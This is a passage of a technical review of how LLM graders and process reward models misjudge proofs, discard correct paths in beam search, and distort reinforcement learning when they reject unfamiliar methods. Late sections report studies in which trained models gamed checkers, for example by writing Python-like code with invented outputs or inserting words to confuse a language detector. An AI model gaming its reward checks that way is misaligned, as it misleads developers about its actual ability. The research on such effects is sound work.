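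Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that graders reject steps unlike their training data. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly failed 12.3% of valid proofs, the highest rate among the seven graders they tested, and they attribute this to a failure to generalise beyond standard proof templates. They also suggest that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 marked solutions to algorithms problems too harshly because correct pseudo-code departed from templates in their training data. These are plausible guesses, but the researchers didn't measure how standard any of the proofs were.

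Their results for other subjects fit the idea less well. Many proofs in complex analysis follow a standard method, yet DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked them about 0.15 lower than the experts did. The researchers think that experts accepted proofs that left out routine steps, while the models marked proofs down for the omissions. In combinatorics, where a solver often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick marked proofs 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of harsh marks, we would expect harsher marks in combinatorics than in complex analysis. This comparison isn't decisive either, because flawed proofs are more common in combinatorics, which leaves more room for marks that are too high.

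Some evidence comes from graders used outside their usual subject. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, process reward models did poorly at choosing among computer programs, and adding more candidates could make their choices worse. The paper attributes this partly to their training, which often covered only mathematics, and partly to a crude way of dividing programs into steps. This evidence is indirect, because the programs tested the graders on a new subject rather than on a new method in a subject they were trained on.

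The paired test suggested above for completers would also work for graders, but researchers would need to add a flawed copy of each solution so that a grader couldn't do well by accepting everything.

### Graders that accept too much

The experts in the university-level study passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows how three graders differed from the experts. I calculated the two approximate figures from each grader's overall pass rate.

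| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all the proofs, closer to the experts' rate than any other grader's, but partly because its wrong rejections offset many of its wrong acceptances. Out of 1,000 such proofs, it would reject 83 valid ones and accept 128 flawed ones.

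Errors by strong solvers are especially hard for graders to catch. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions from a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

In one example, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose odd primes, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. The weak solver contradicted itself and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18. When GPT-4o was the solver, it forgot the case in which both choose 2 and answered 25/36, but its solution was otherwise consistent. That consistency misled Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted the solution and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, even though it worked out the right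 answer when grading the weak solver.

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six graders that Ma and colleagues compared gave marks that were too high, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points out of 7. On problems that o3 could not solve well itself, it over-scored proofs by 1.4 points on average. This is compatible with the finding that graders reject more correct solutions on hard problems, because that finding covers only correct solutions, while most proofs of problems that o3 can't solve are flawed. A grader that can't solve a problem is likely to be worse at judging both correct and flawed proofs.

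Whether a grader makes more wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances depends on how many of the solutions are valid. At the rates in the table, DeepSeek-V3 would make more wrongful rejections if over 76% of the proofs were valid. The experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs. For 1,000 proofs with that pass rate, DeepSeek-V3 would make 106 wrongful rejections and 54 wrongful acceptances. The estimate of 54 is probably too low, since graders miss more of the errors that strong solvers make.

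A low average rejection rate for valid proofs doesn't show that a grader accepts unfamiliar methods. If 2% of valid proofs used a rare method, a grader could reject all of them and still accept 98% of valid proofs.

A lenient grader's approval does little to help a new method, because it is weak evidence that a proof is valid. Suppose again that 5 of 100 unfamiliar proofs are valid. If GPT-5.2 Pro's rates apply to them, its acceptance raises the chance that a proof is valid from 5% to only 11%. With Llama 4 Maverick, the chance rises to about 6%.

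### Instructions that leave room for other methods

To reduce the risk of relying too heavily on a reference solution, ProofGrader's instructions describe it as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows one way to earn full marks. If a proof takes another valid route, the grader must match its steps to the parts of the marking scheme that play the same logical role. The grader may not deduct marks merely because the steps come in a different order or use different lemmas.

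A marking scheme can also list several routes. One problem in the data set is to prove that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots. The scheme gives two points for a complete proof using either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. The grader would have to recognise for itself that a third kind of proof is also valid.

Ma and colleagues compared these flexible instructions with strict ones, which told graders to penalise any departure from the marking scheme. Each pair in the table gives the flexible result first. Ranking agreement measures how closely a grader's ranking of the proofs for each problem matched the experts' ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement.

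| Grader | Average error in points | Average over-scoring in points | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 → 1.10 | −0.01 → −0.30 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 → 1.27 | 0.76 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 → 1.23 | 0.63 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.48 |

Strict instructions lowered all three graders' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This reduced the average error of the two graders that had been too generous and increased the error of o3, which had not been too generous. The researchers conclude that mid-tier models benefit from more prescriptive guidance. But all three graders became slightly worse at ranking the proofs, so the two graders' improvement may come from lower marks rather than better judgement. A developer could lower the marks by subtracting a constant, without penalising proofs for using other methods. The ranking results are rough because there were only three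 proofs per problem.

Such instructions may also have little effect on graders. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro one rubric that asked for general logical soundness and another that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation between its marks and the experts' hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that better grading will require training models differently, not more detailed instructions. If so, telling a grader to accept unfamiliar methods may not help much either. However, the strict instructions in the competition study did lower marks by 4–5% of the scale, which could decide a borderline case.

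Another safeguard is to require the grader to name a specific error before rejecting a solution. ProofGrader must list the errors it finds, and the list may be empty only if the proof gets full marks. But GPT-4o named a specific error in the problem about the two bags that didn't exist, so it is important to check the alleged error a second time, as the two-part system of Nie and colleagues does.

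Repeated readings help only a little. When Ma and colleagues took the median of five o3 readings, the average error fell from 0.98 to 0.93 points. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five different models reduced favouritism without eliminating it. Dropping the requirements on which models disagreed most also reduced it. That may be sensible for a benchmark, but if graders disagree about a solution that uses a new method, sending it to a person would be better than discarding it.

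Graders could also be allowed to give no verdict, as INSAIT's human graders are when a solution is beyond their expertise. The standard instructions in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues forced graders to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". Mahinpei and colleagues recommend using models to flag possible problems for a person, who then decides the final mark. If a grader could report that it didn't recognise a step, that person could at least distinguish this from a claim that the step is false. But the grader would have to detect its own confusion, and GPT-4o gave the probability as 1/5 with no sign of doubt in its explanation.

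## Search that discards every correct path

The graders in the previous section read finished solutions, but developers also use scorers to decide which unfinished solutions a model should continue. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters, guided by a process reward model, roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems. But if the scorer wrongly rejects a step, the model never finishes that solution, so nobody finds out that it would have worked.

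### How beam search works

The simplest common method is *step-level beam search*:

1. The model writes K candidate first steps.
2. A scorer rates each candidate.
3. The search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores, called the *beam*, and deletes the others.
4. The model writes K/b possible next steps for each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has b finished solutions.

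Beam search never returns to a deleted step, unlike AlphaGo's search, which could revisit a neglected move. The scorer can't learn from later steps either, because developers freeze it after training, as *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes.

Suppose the two numbers in the school problem must still add up to 10 but have a product of 22. The model can factor quadratics into whole numbers and knows no other way to solve them. The scorer has mostly seen factoring. With K = 4 and b = 2, the first round might look like this:

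| First step | Score | Where the model can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numbers x and 10 − x. | 0.9 | x² − 10x + 22 = 0, which has no whole-number factors |
| Call the numbers x and 22/x. | 0.8 | The same equation |
| List the factor pairs of 22. | 0.7 | 1 + 22 = 23 and 2 + 11 = 13, so neither pair works |
| The numbers average 5, so call them 5 + u and 5 − u. | 0.3 | u² = 3, so the numbers are 5 + √3 and 5 − √3 |

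The search keeps the first two steps and deletes the last two. The scorer might have given 0.95 to "25 − u² = 22" and to "u² = 3", but the model never writes those lines. If the model had finished all four solutions, one would have been right, and anyone could have confirmed it by adding and multiplying the two numbers.

All four first steps are valid, so the scorer didn't accept anything false. Someone who could complete the square would get the answer from the first one. The search failed because the scorer gave higher scores to steps that this model couldn't finish. Whether a step survives depends on its rivals' scores. A score of 0.3 would have been enough against rivals with 0.2, but even 0.79 would have been too low against these. The search can therefore discard a correct step that the scorer hasn't marked as wrong.

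A path also has to survive every round. If the only correct path has a 90% chance of surviving each of ten rounds, it has a 35% chance of reaching the end.

### Winning with one sample, losing with 32

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes several independent solutions. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH.

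They also tried two kinds of scorer. An outcome-trained scorer learned to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. A step-trained scorer learned from the Monte Carlo labels of *Math-Shepherd*. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

With both scorers and on both sets of problems, guided search did better when each method produced one solution and worse when each produced 32. The table shows the difference in coverage on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, with negative values where guided search did worse.

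| Problems | Outcome-trained, 1 solution | Outcome-trained, 32 solutions | Step-trained, 1 solution | Step-trained, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

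The outcome-trained scorer's deficit on Level 5 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the researchers left that level out of the training data. The test problems were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change. But the researchers trained both the model and the scorer without Level 5, which may have made correct paths rarer. The result is also only indirect evidence about unfamiliar techniques, because they left out a difficulty level rather than a method. The step-trained scorer's deficit hardly changed, perhaps because it was already so large. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data made that scorer worse.

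The comparison favours guided search in one way, because the search writes eight candidates per step for every solution it finishes. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, a follow-up by the same team (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), gives figures for Mistral on GSM8K. One guided solution was right 75.4% of the time and one unguided solution 52.9%, but eight unguided solutions included a correct one 84.7% of the time. Coverage favours repeated sampling in another way, because somebody still has to pick out the correct solution. That is easy if a program such as Lean can check the results, but otherwise it may require another fallible scorer.

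### Where the correct paths went

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every round of searches that used the outcome-trained scorer and kept 8 of 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the model had produced at least one correct path in some round and the search deleted all of them. In the remaining failures, the model did not produce a correct path at some stage. These deletions were most common when few candidates were correct.

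In a separate test of the first round, increasing the number of candidates to as many as 256 gave more problems a correct path, but the scorers became only slightly better at keeping one, and sometimes became worse.

To decide which paths were correct, the researchers had the model continue each one 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a path as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Nobody checked the paths by reading them. This is the hard Monte Carlo label again, so it can miss valid paths that the model can't finish and count paths with errors that the model recovers from. If the model finishes an unfamiliar path only 2% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 72% of cases, and the study would not count deleting that path as a mistake. The figure of 77% to 89% could therefore be too low or too high, and it doesn't show how many of the deleted paths used unusual methods.

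### Which mistake costs more?

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting a false step does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because a false step leads the system down a wrong path, while a wrongful rejection mainly makes it explore more. They introduce PRISM, a training method that teaches a scorer to rank correct steps above plausible false ones.

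They prove their point for *best-of-N* selection, where the model writes N independent solutions and a scorer chooses one it accepts. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, α the rate of wrongful acceptance and β the rate of wrongful rejection. As N grows, the chance of choosing a correct solution approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

Suppose 20% of sampled solutions are correct. If a scorer accepts every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones, the chance of picking a correct solution from those it accepts is at most 71%, however many are sampled. If a scorer instead rejects half of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones, that chance approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. The second scorer needs about twice as many samples as one that makes no mistakes. It has a 97% chance of accepting at least one correct solution among 32 samples, while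 a scorer with no mistakes would need only 16.

This is a good argument when a problem has many correct solutions and the scorer's mistakes are scattered among them. It is weaker if the scorer makes both kinds of mistake, because wrongful rejections then lower the ceiling too. With α at 10% and β at 50%, the ceiling falls from 71% to 56%.

The argument fails for a problem when every correct solution depends on one method that the scorer always rejects. Then β is 1 for that problem, and drawing more samples doesn't help. As with the graders in the previous section, a low average can hide this. If 5 problems in 100 need such a method and the scorer accepts every correct solution to the rest, β can average only 5%. With α at zero, the formula then wrongly predicts eventual success on all 100.

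Beam search makes the loss worse because its samples aren't independent. When it deletes a first step, it also deletes everything that could have followed. Suppose the search deletes each correct candidate with a probability of 20%, and the deletions are independent. If every round has five correct candidates, the search keeps at least one in all ten rounds 99.7% of the time. If every round has only one, that falls to 11%. Once every correct path is gone, exploring more can't help unless the model happens to write a deleted step again on another branch or somebody restarts the search.

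By contrast, *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes how a wrongful rejection can permanently remove a promising branch, while a wrongful acceptance can waste much of the search budget. In beam search, a wrongful acceptance can also cause a wrongful rejection, because a false step that scores too high can push a correct step out of the beam even if the correct step is scored accurately. Joo and Klabjan show that this becomes more likely as the number of false candidates grows, since each is another chance for the scorer to produce a score that is much too high.

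Agrawal and colleagues have evidence that their priority improves results on average. On a benchmark of step labels, PRISM reduced wrongful acceptances from 69% to 47% and raised wrongful rejections from 4% to 13%. Search guided by the new scorer still solved more competition and programming problems. But if rejections were independent, the chance that a scorer accepts every step of a correct ten-step solution would fall from about 65% to 26%. On the Olympiad-level problems of ProcessBench, the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6% by the third stage of training. The trade could therefore be worthwhile for most problems but harmful for a problem whose only solution is unfamiliar.

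Theoretical guarantees for beam search may not cover this case either. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study problems with one best response, using the model's own probabilities as scores. Their guarantee assumes that the beginning of this response is always more probable than any other beginning of the same length. They also construct a case that violates this assumption, in which a search that keeps one candidate discards the best response at least 75% of the time, however many samples it takes. The assumption is likely to fail when the best response uses a method unfamiliar to the model.

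### Relying less on the scorer

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the scorer's influence. The first is to draw the survivors at random, giving a candidate with score s a weight of

$$e^{s/T},$$

where a larger *temperature* T makes the weights more equal. In the example with the product of 22, the averaging step had no chance of surviving the first round. If the search draws two different candidates with T = 1, it survives 36% of the time.

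Random selection kept at least one correct path more often than strict ranking did. At temperature T = 10, the gain was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on Level 5 problems, the hardest, when training had left that level out. The choice is nearly random at that temperature, because a step scored 0.9 is only 6% more likely to be drawn first than one scored 0.3.

The second way is to have the model finish each partial solution once and have the same scorer rate the result. The search can use this rating alone or average it with the original score. Using it alone worked best, with gains of 1.7 points on MATH and 2.5 on the unseen Level 5 problems. This method would help the averaging step if the scorer recognised the finished solution as correct, but not if the model usually failed to finish it.

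Both tests measured only whether a round kept a correct path, not how many more problems the search solved. A search that keeps an unfamiliar step by random draw in one round can still discard it in the next.

The team's follow-up method deals more directly with unfamiliar steps. Its scorer gives a range of plausible values for each step, and the range is wider for steps unlike its training data. The search draws a value from each range and keeps the highest, so an uncertain step sometimes beats a familiar one. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, this raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, almost level with the 90.8% of repeated sampling. With one solution, it reached only 67.8%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary guided search. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method was ineffective on MATH, where the scorer was too poor for measuring uncertainty to help much.

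### Tests with better scorers and larger models

A better scorer seems to help, but not enough to make guided search clearly worthwhile. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels that a second model had filtered. Across 23 sets of problems, beam search averaged 71.9% accuracy and best-of-8 selection with the same scorer averaged 72.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Beam search also generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the scorer sometimes ranked a wrong solution above a correct one even when both were complete. Its scores were less reliable on problems unlike its training data. They were also less reliable for early steps than for late ones, and deleting an early step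 removes more possible continuations.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested the largest models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, widening the beam left accuracy flat or reduced it. However, the search ranked partial solutions by the model's own probabilities, so the result doesn't show how a trained step scorer would perform with these models.

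Joo and Klabjan change which candidates the search keeps by subtracting a penalty when the surviving candidates resemble one another. In the example, the two surviving first steps lead to the same equation, so with this penalty the search could keep the averaging step in place of one of them. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64 candidates, the method solved 70.2% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 66.4% for ordinary guided search and 65.8% for best-of-N. The gain is encouraging, but they tested only two small models and didn't check whether the extra solutions used unusual methods.

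Another option is to let the search backtrack. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small scoring errors can add up over a long text, and propose a random walk that sometimes erases its latest step instead of adding another. The walk can therefore leave a bad branch and later try one it had passed over. They prove that this backtracking keeps a broad class of scoring errors from growing with the length of the text. Their experiments covered tasks such as writing balanced brackets and Python test cases, so they don't show whether the method would recover an unfamiliar first step in a mathematics problem.

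## What training on step labels would do to a new method

When a checker rejects a correct step during search, the error affects only that problem. Training on the same rejection has a more lasting effect because it makes the model less likely to write such a step again.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker rewards some of them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded solutions likelier and the others less likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. A solution with reward r gets the *advantage*

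$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}},$$

and training makes it likelier if A is positive. If two of eight solutions earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. A correct solution that the checker wrongly rejects is one of the six, so training pushes it down exactly as it does a wrong answer.

### A better method that loses

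Suppose a model can use two methods on a certain kind of problem, and its developers reward a solution only if the final answer is right and the checker accepts every step.

| | Conventional method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that the checker accepts each step | 98% for all ten steps | 98% for eight steps, 40% for two unfamiliar ones |
| Chance that it accepts all ten | 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% | 0.98⁸ × 0.4² = 13.6% |
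| Chance of a reward | 24.5% | 8.2% |

The new method is right twice as often but earns a third of the reward. If the checker accepts each unfamiliar step with probability a, the new method comes out ahead only when

$$0.6\,a^2 > 0.3\times 0.98^2,$$

which means a must exceed about 0.69. The other eight steps cancel out.

The threshold rises with the number of unfamiliar steps, from 0.49 for one to 0.91 for ten, so a method that is unfamiliar throughout needs a checker that already accepts nearly all of it. The calculation also assumes that the checker judges each step independently. If it always accepts or rejects both unfamiliar steps together, the threshold for two steps falls to 0.48, and the new method at 40% still loses.

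Other ways of setting the reward give different results. In the table, the rows that use an average are calculated with the acceptance rates as step scores, on the assumption that right and wrong solutions get the same scores.

| Reward | Conventional method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and every step accepted | 0.245 | 0.082 |
| Right answer only | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Average step score only | 0.980 | 0.864 |
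| Right answer plus average step score | 1.280 | 1.464 |

Averaging the step scores penalizes the new method less than requiring every step to pass, since two low scores lower its reward by only 0.116. But the average alone doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the conventional method would score higher even if it never solved anything. Adding a reward for correct answers to the average fixes this here, but not on harder problems. If the new method succeeds 10% of the time and the conventional method never does, the conventional method still gets the higher reward, 0.980 against 0.964, for ten tidy steps that never lead to a solution.

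### Repeating the training

Suppose the model starts by using each method half the time, and developers repeatedly retrain it on its own rewarded solutions. Under the strict rule, each round divides the odds that the model uses the new method by three. After five rounds, the model uses it 0.4% of the time, and overall accuracy has fallen from 45% to about 30%. If the reward depends only on the answer, each round doubles the odds, and accuracy reaches 59% after five rounds. Real training moves in smaller steps and also improves the model's skill at each method, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its speed.

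The checker would appear to improve during the harmful run because the model stops writing most of the correct solutions that the checker rejects. The checker accepts 36% of the model's correct solutions at the start and 81% after five rounds, although nobody has changed it.

Training on problems that only the new method can solve could save it. On these problems, the 8.2% of new-method solutions that are rewarded don't compete with solutions from other methods, so any reward pushes the model toward the new method. Progress would be slow, because about half of all groups of eight new-method solutions would contain no rewarded one. If the checker always rejects one of the method's steps, even these problems provide no reward.

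Better wording could also preserve the new method. A checker that rejects "call the numbers 5 + u and 5 − u" might accept the same step with a sentence explaining why the numbers lie equally far from 5. If explained steps pass 90% of the time, solutions that contain them earn a reward 41% of the time, and training will favour them over both the unexplained version and the conventional method. The step labels will then have taught the model to justify its steps, which is a good result. The new method disappears only if the checker rejects every wording the model is likely to try.

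### Random rejection and rejection of one method

The 36% acceptance rate does not by itself explain the harm. A checker that accepted a random 36% of all correct solutions would reward the conventional method 10.9% of the time and the new one 21.8%. The new method would keep its two-to-one lead, so training would still favour it, though with fewer rewards to learn from.

Random wrongful acceptances shrink the lead further without reversing it, up to a point. If ρ⁻ is the rate of wrongful rejection and ρ⁺ the rate of wrongful acceptance, a method with success rate s earns an average reward of

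$$\rho^+ + J s, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

The gap between the two methods is therefore 0.3 × J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning and found that the model improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They found the predicted boundary at zero in experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise. They conclude that when J is positive, noise mainly changes how long learning takes.

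In the worked example, the model gets worse even though J starts at 0.36. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes that the checker treats all correct solutions alike. Here the checker accepts 82% of correct solutions by one method and 14% by the other, a difference that is lost when J is averaged over both.

Even random errors can lower a model's final accuracy. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Noise weakens the rewards but not this penalty, so the two balance at a lower level of skill. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that, with such a penalty, final accuracy is strictly lower than it would be without noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two small Qwen models on grade-school problems, the loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computing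 power.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study it cites, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model still scored 72% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76% without noise. In another set-up, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. In theory, random errors only slow learning, but that summary is too optimistic for a developer with a fixed budget.

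### Errors planted on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (May 2026) tested non-random errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and planted a particular error in the checker for each run. The table gives the share of new sums that the trained models solved.

| What the checker did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
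|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that lacked the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

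Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of the wrongful rejections as a delay, in which training lagged behind the run with a perfect checker and then reached a similar level. This fits Qwen well but fits OLMo less well, which finished 13.5 points lower after random rejections and 8.9 points lower when the checker required the mark. A longer run might have closed those gaps.

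Wrongful acceptances did much more harm. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly" or any answer within 10% of the right one, accuracy rose and then plateaued. Once nearly every solution earned a reward, GRPO-style training had no differences in reward left to learn from. When the checker rewarded "python", accuracy collapsed because the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and the reward reinforced this habit. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because it tended to come before sound arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the result. When the researchers limited the tolerance to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at first but training went worse.

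The most extreme test of wrongful rejection used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

It is reassuring that neither model's accuracy collapsed, even though the checker began by rejecting almost all correct work. The result is less reassuring about methods, because Qwen avoided collapse by abandoning what the checker rejected. It lost little accuracy because it can add in Chinese. If the checker had rejected the better of two methods, the same switch would have reduced accuracy, as in the worked example. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if the checker rejects every answer in a subject, a model's performance on that subject can at best plateau.

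None of the 58 studies, as Gupta and Joshi describe them, trains a model with a checker that rejects a genuinely new method. The prediction that training would make a model stop using such a method therefore rests on calculation and on experiments with formats and languages. Researchers could probably test it directly by teaching a model two methods of different reliability, rejecting steps from the more reliable one at a controlled rate, and tracking how often the model uses each. They would still have to show that a taught method behaves like one the model found for itself.

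### Models that learn to please a step scorer

Experiments with real step scores show a related problem. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (first posted January 2025) describes training on math problems with pictures. Its scorer learned from Monte Carlo labels and from solutions in which another model had inserted a misreading of the picture. One training run added the average step score to the reward for a right answer, and another also rewarded each step separately. Both runs ended with lower test accuracy than training on answers alone.

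The solutions also became shorter, with fewer steps. The paper attributes this to the scorer's training data, in which every step after a first error counted as wrong, so the scorer tended to give late steps low scores. It describes the results as "conservative analyses and concise responses" that avoided the scorer's scrutiny. In one example, three neighbouring angles are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, and the lines that halve the two outer angles are 84° apart. The model restated this correctly in three steps, then wrongly took 2/9 of 84°, about 18.7°, as the first angle. The 84° covers half of each outer angle and all of the middle one, or six of the nine parts, so the first angle is 2/6 of 84°, or 28°.

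This resembles the tidy failures that an average can reward, but the paper gives only two examples of the pattern. It did not measure how often the pattern occurred or whether the model dropped unusual methods.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a larger effect when the product of the step scores was the whole reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of grade-school problems after this training, compared with 71% after training on answers. With 7 billion parameters, the difference almost disappeared (92.0% against 92.3%), so the damage isn't inevitable.

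They also had a second scorer judge the small model's work on hard problems. The average score was 0.51 from the scorer used in training and 0.03 from the second. The model had evidently learned to produce what the training scorer in particular rated highly. That plausibly included conventional-looking steps, though the published examples mostly show a verbose style.

### Correcting for a known rejection rate

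If developers know how often a checker errs, they can adjust the rewards. Solving the formula for the average reward gives the corrected value

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on labelled data and gained up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed a second correction that needs only the rate at which correct answers are rejected. They estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a simpler program rejected.

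Dividing both rewards by a single acceptance rate would not help the new method. In the worked example, dividing by the average rate of 36% raises the conventional method's reward from 24.5% to 67% and the new method's from 8.2% to 22%, so the conventional method's reward is still three times as large. El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates vary between questions but not between solutions to the same question, and the two methods are competing solutions to the same question.

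Using a separate rate for each method would recover the true 30% and 60%. But to estimate the new method's rate, developers need solutions by that method that they already know are correct, so someone must have recognised the method first. Each accepted new-method solution would also have to count about seven times, which makes training noisy, and this weighting can't help if the checker accepts none.

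Averages hide similar differences even for final answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four common checkers. One checker rejected 38% of the rewritten sets but none of the unreduced fractions.

Rechecking can work when the second checker can recognize the feature that caused the rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction by Cai and colleagues raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the first checker was rejecting certain answer formats. A small language model can easily recognize that 12/36 equals 1/3, but it may be no better than the first checker at following an unfamiliar argument. In a different study, the correction failed even with the true error rates when the answer key contained mistakes typical of the model in training.

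### Letting a right answer override a step label

Agrawal, Liu and Huang use step scores only when every solution in a group has a wrong final answer. If some are right and some wrong, the reward depends only on the answers. This protects the new method on problems it solves, even if the scorer rates its steps poorly. Trained this way, the small model solved 72% of the grade-school problems, slightly more than when trained on answers alone. The larger model matched or beat answer-only training on all six test sets.

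The protection is weakest on the hardest problems. If the new method succeeds 5% of the time and nothing else works, all eight solutions in a group fail about two times in three, even if they all use it. Training then encourages the failures with higher step scores, and a conventional dead end may score better than a promising attempt by the new method. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that their rule is unaffected if the scorer raises, lowers or rescales all its scores for a problem in the same way, but their proof does not cover a scorer that marks down only one method.

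A milder version reduces the reward for a right answer when a step looks doubtful. In the multimodal study, such solutions earned a reward of 1 − γ. With γ at 0.5, the model averaged 58.2% on six test sets, up from 54.7% before training. With γ at 1, which is close to the strict rule in the worked example, it averaged 56.3%. In the worked example, the new method comes out ahead if γ is below about 0.65.

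Both versions lose some of the benefit of step labels, because they reward solutions that reach a right answer by bad reasoning. They also need a program that recognises right answers. The checkers Xin tested accepted between 54% and 95% of identical rewrites, and one rejected 35% of those involving square roots. For two numbers with sum 10 and product 22, averaging gives 5 + √3, while the quadratic formula gives the same number as (10 + √12)/2. A checker that compares text may accept only the form in the answer key, so a correct solution by a new method can go unrewarded because of how its final answer is written.

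Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker for only some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to raise the plateaus, but preventing collapse took one in two. The new method in the worked example would need it more often than that. A round of training on answers doubles the method's odds and a round on step labels cuts them to a third, so developers would have to run about eight answer rounds for every five step-label rounds to keep its odds from falling.

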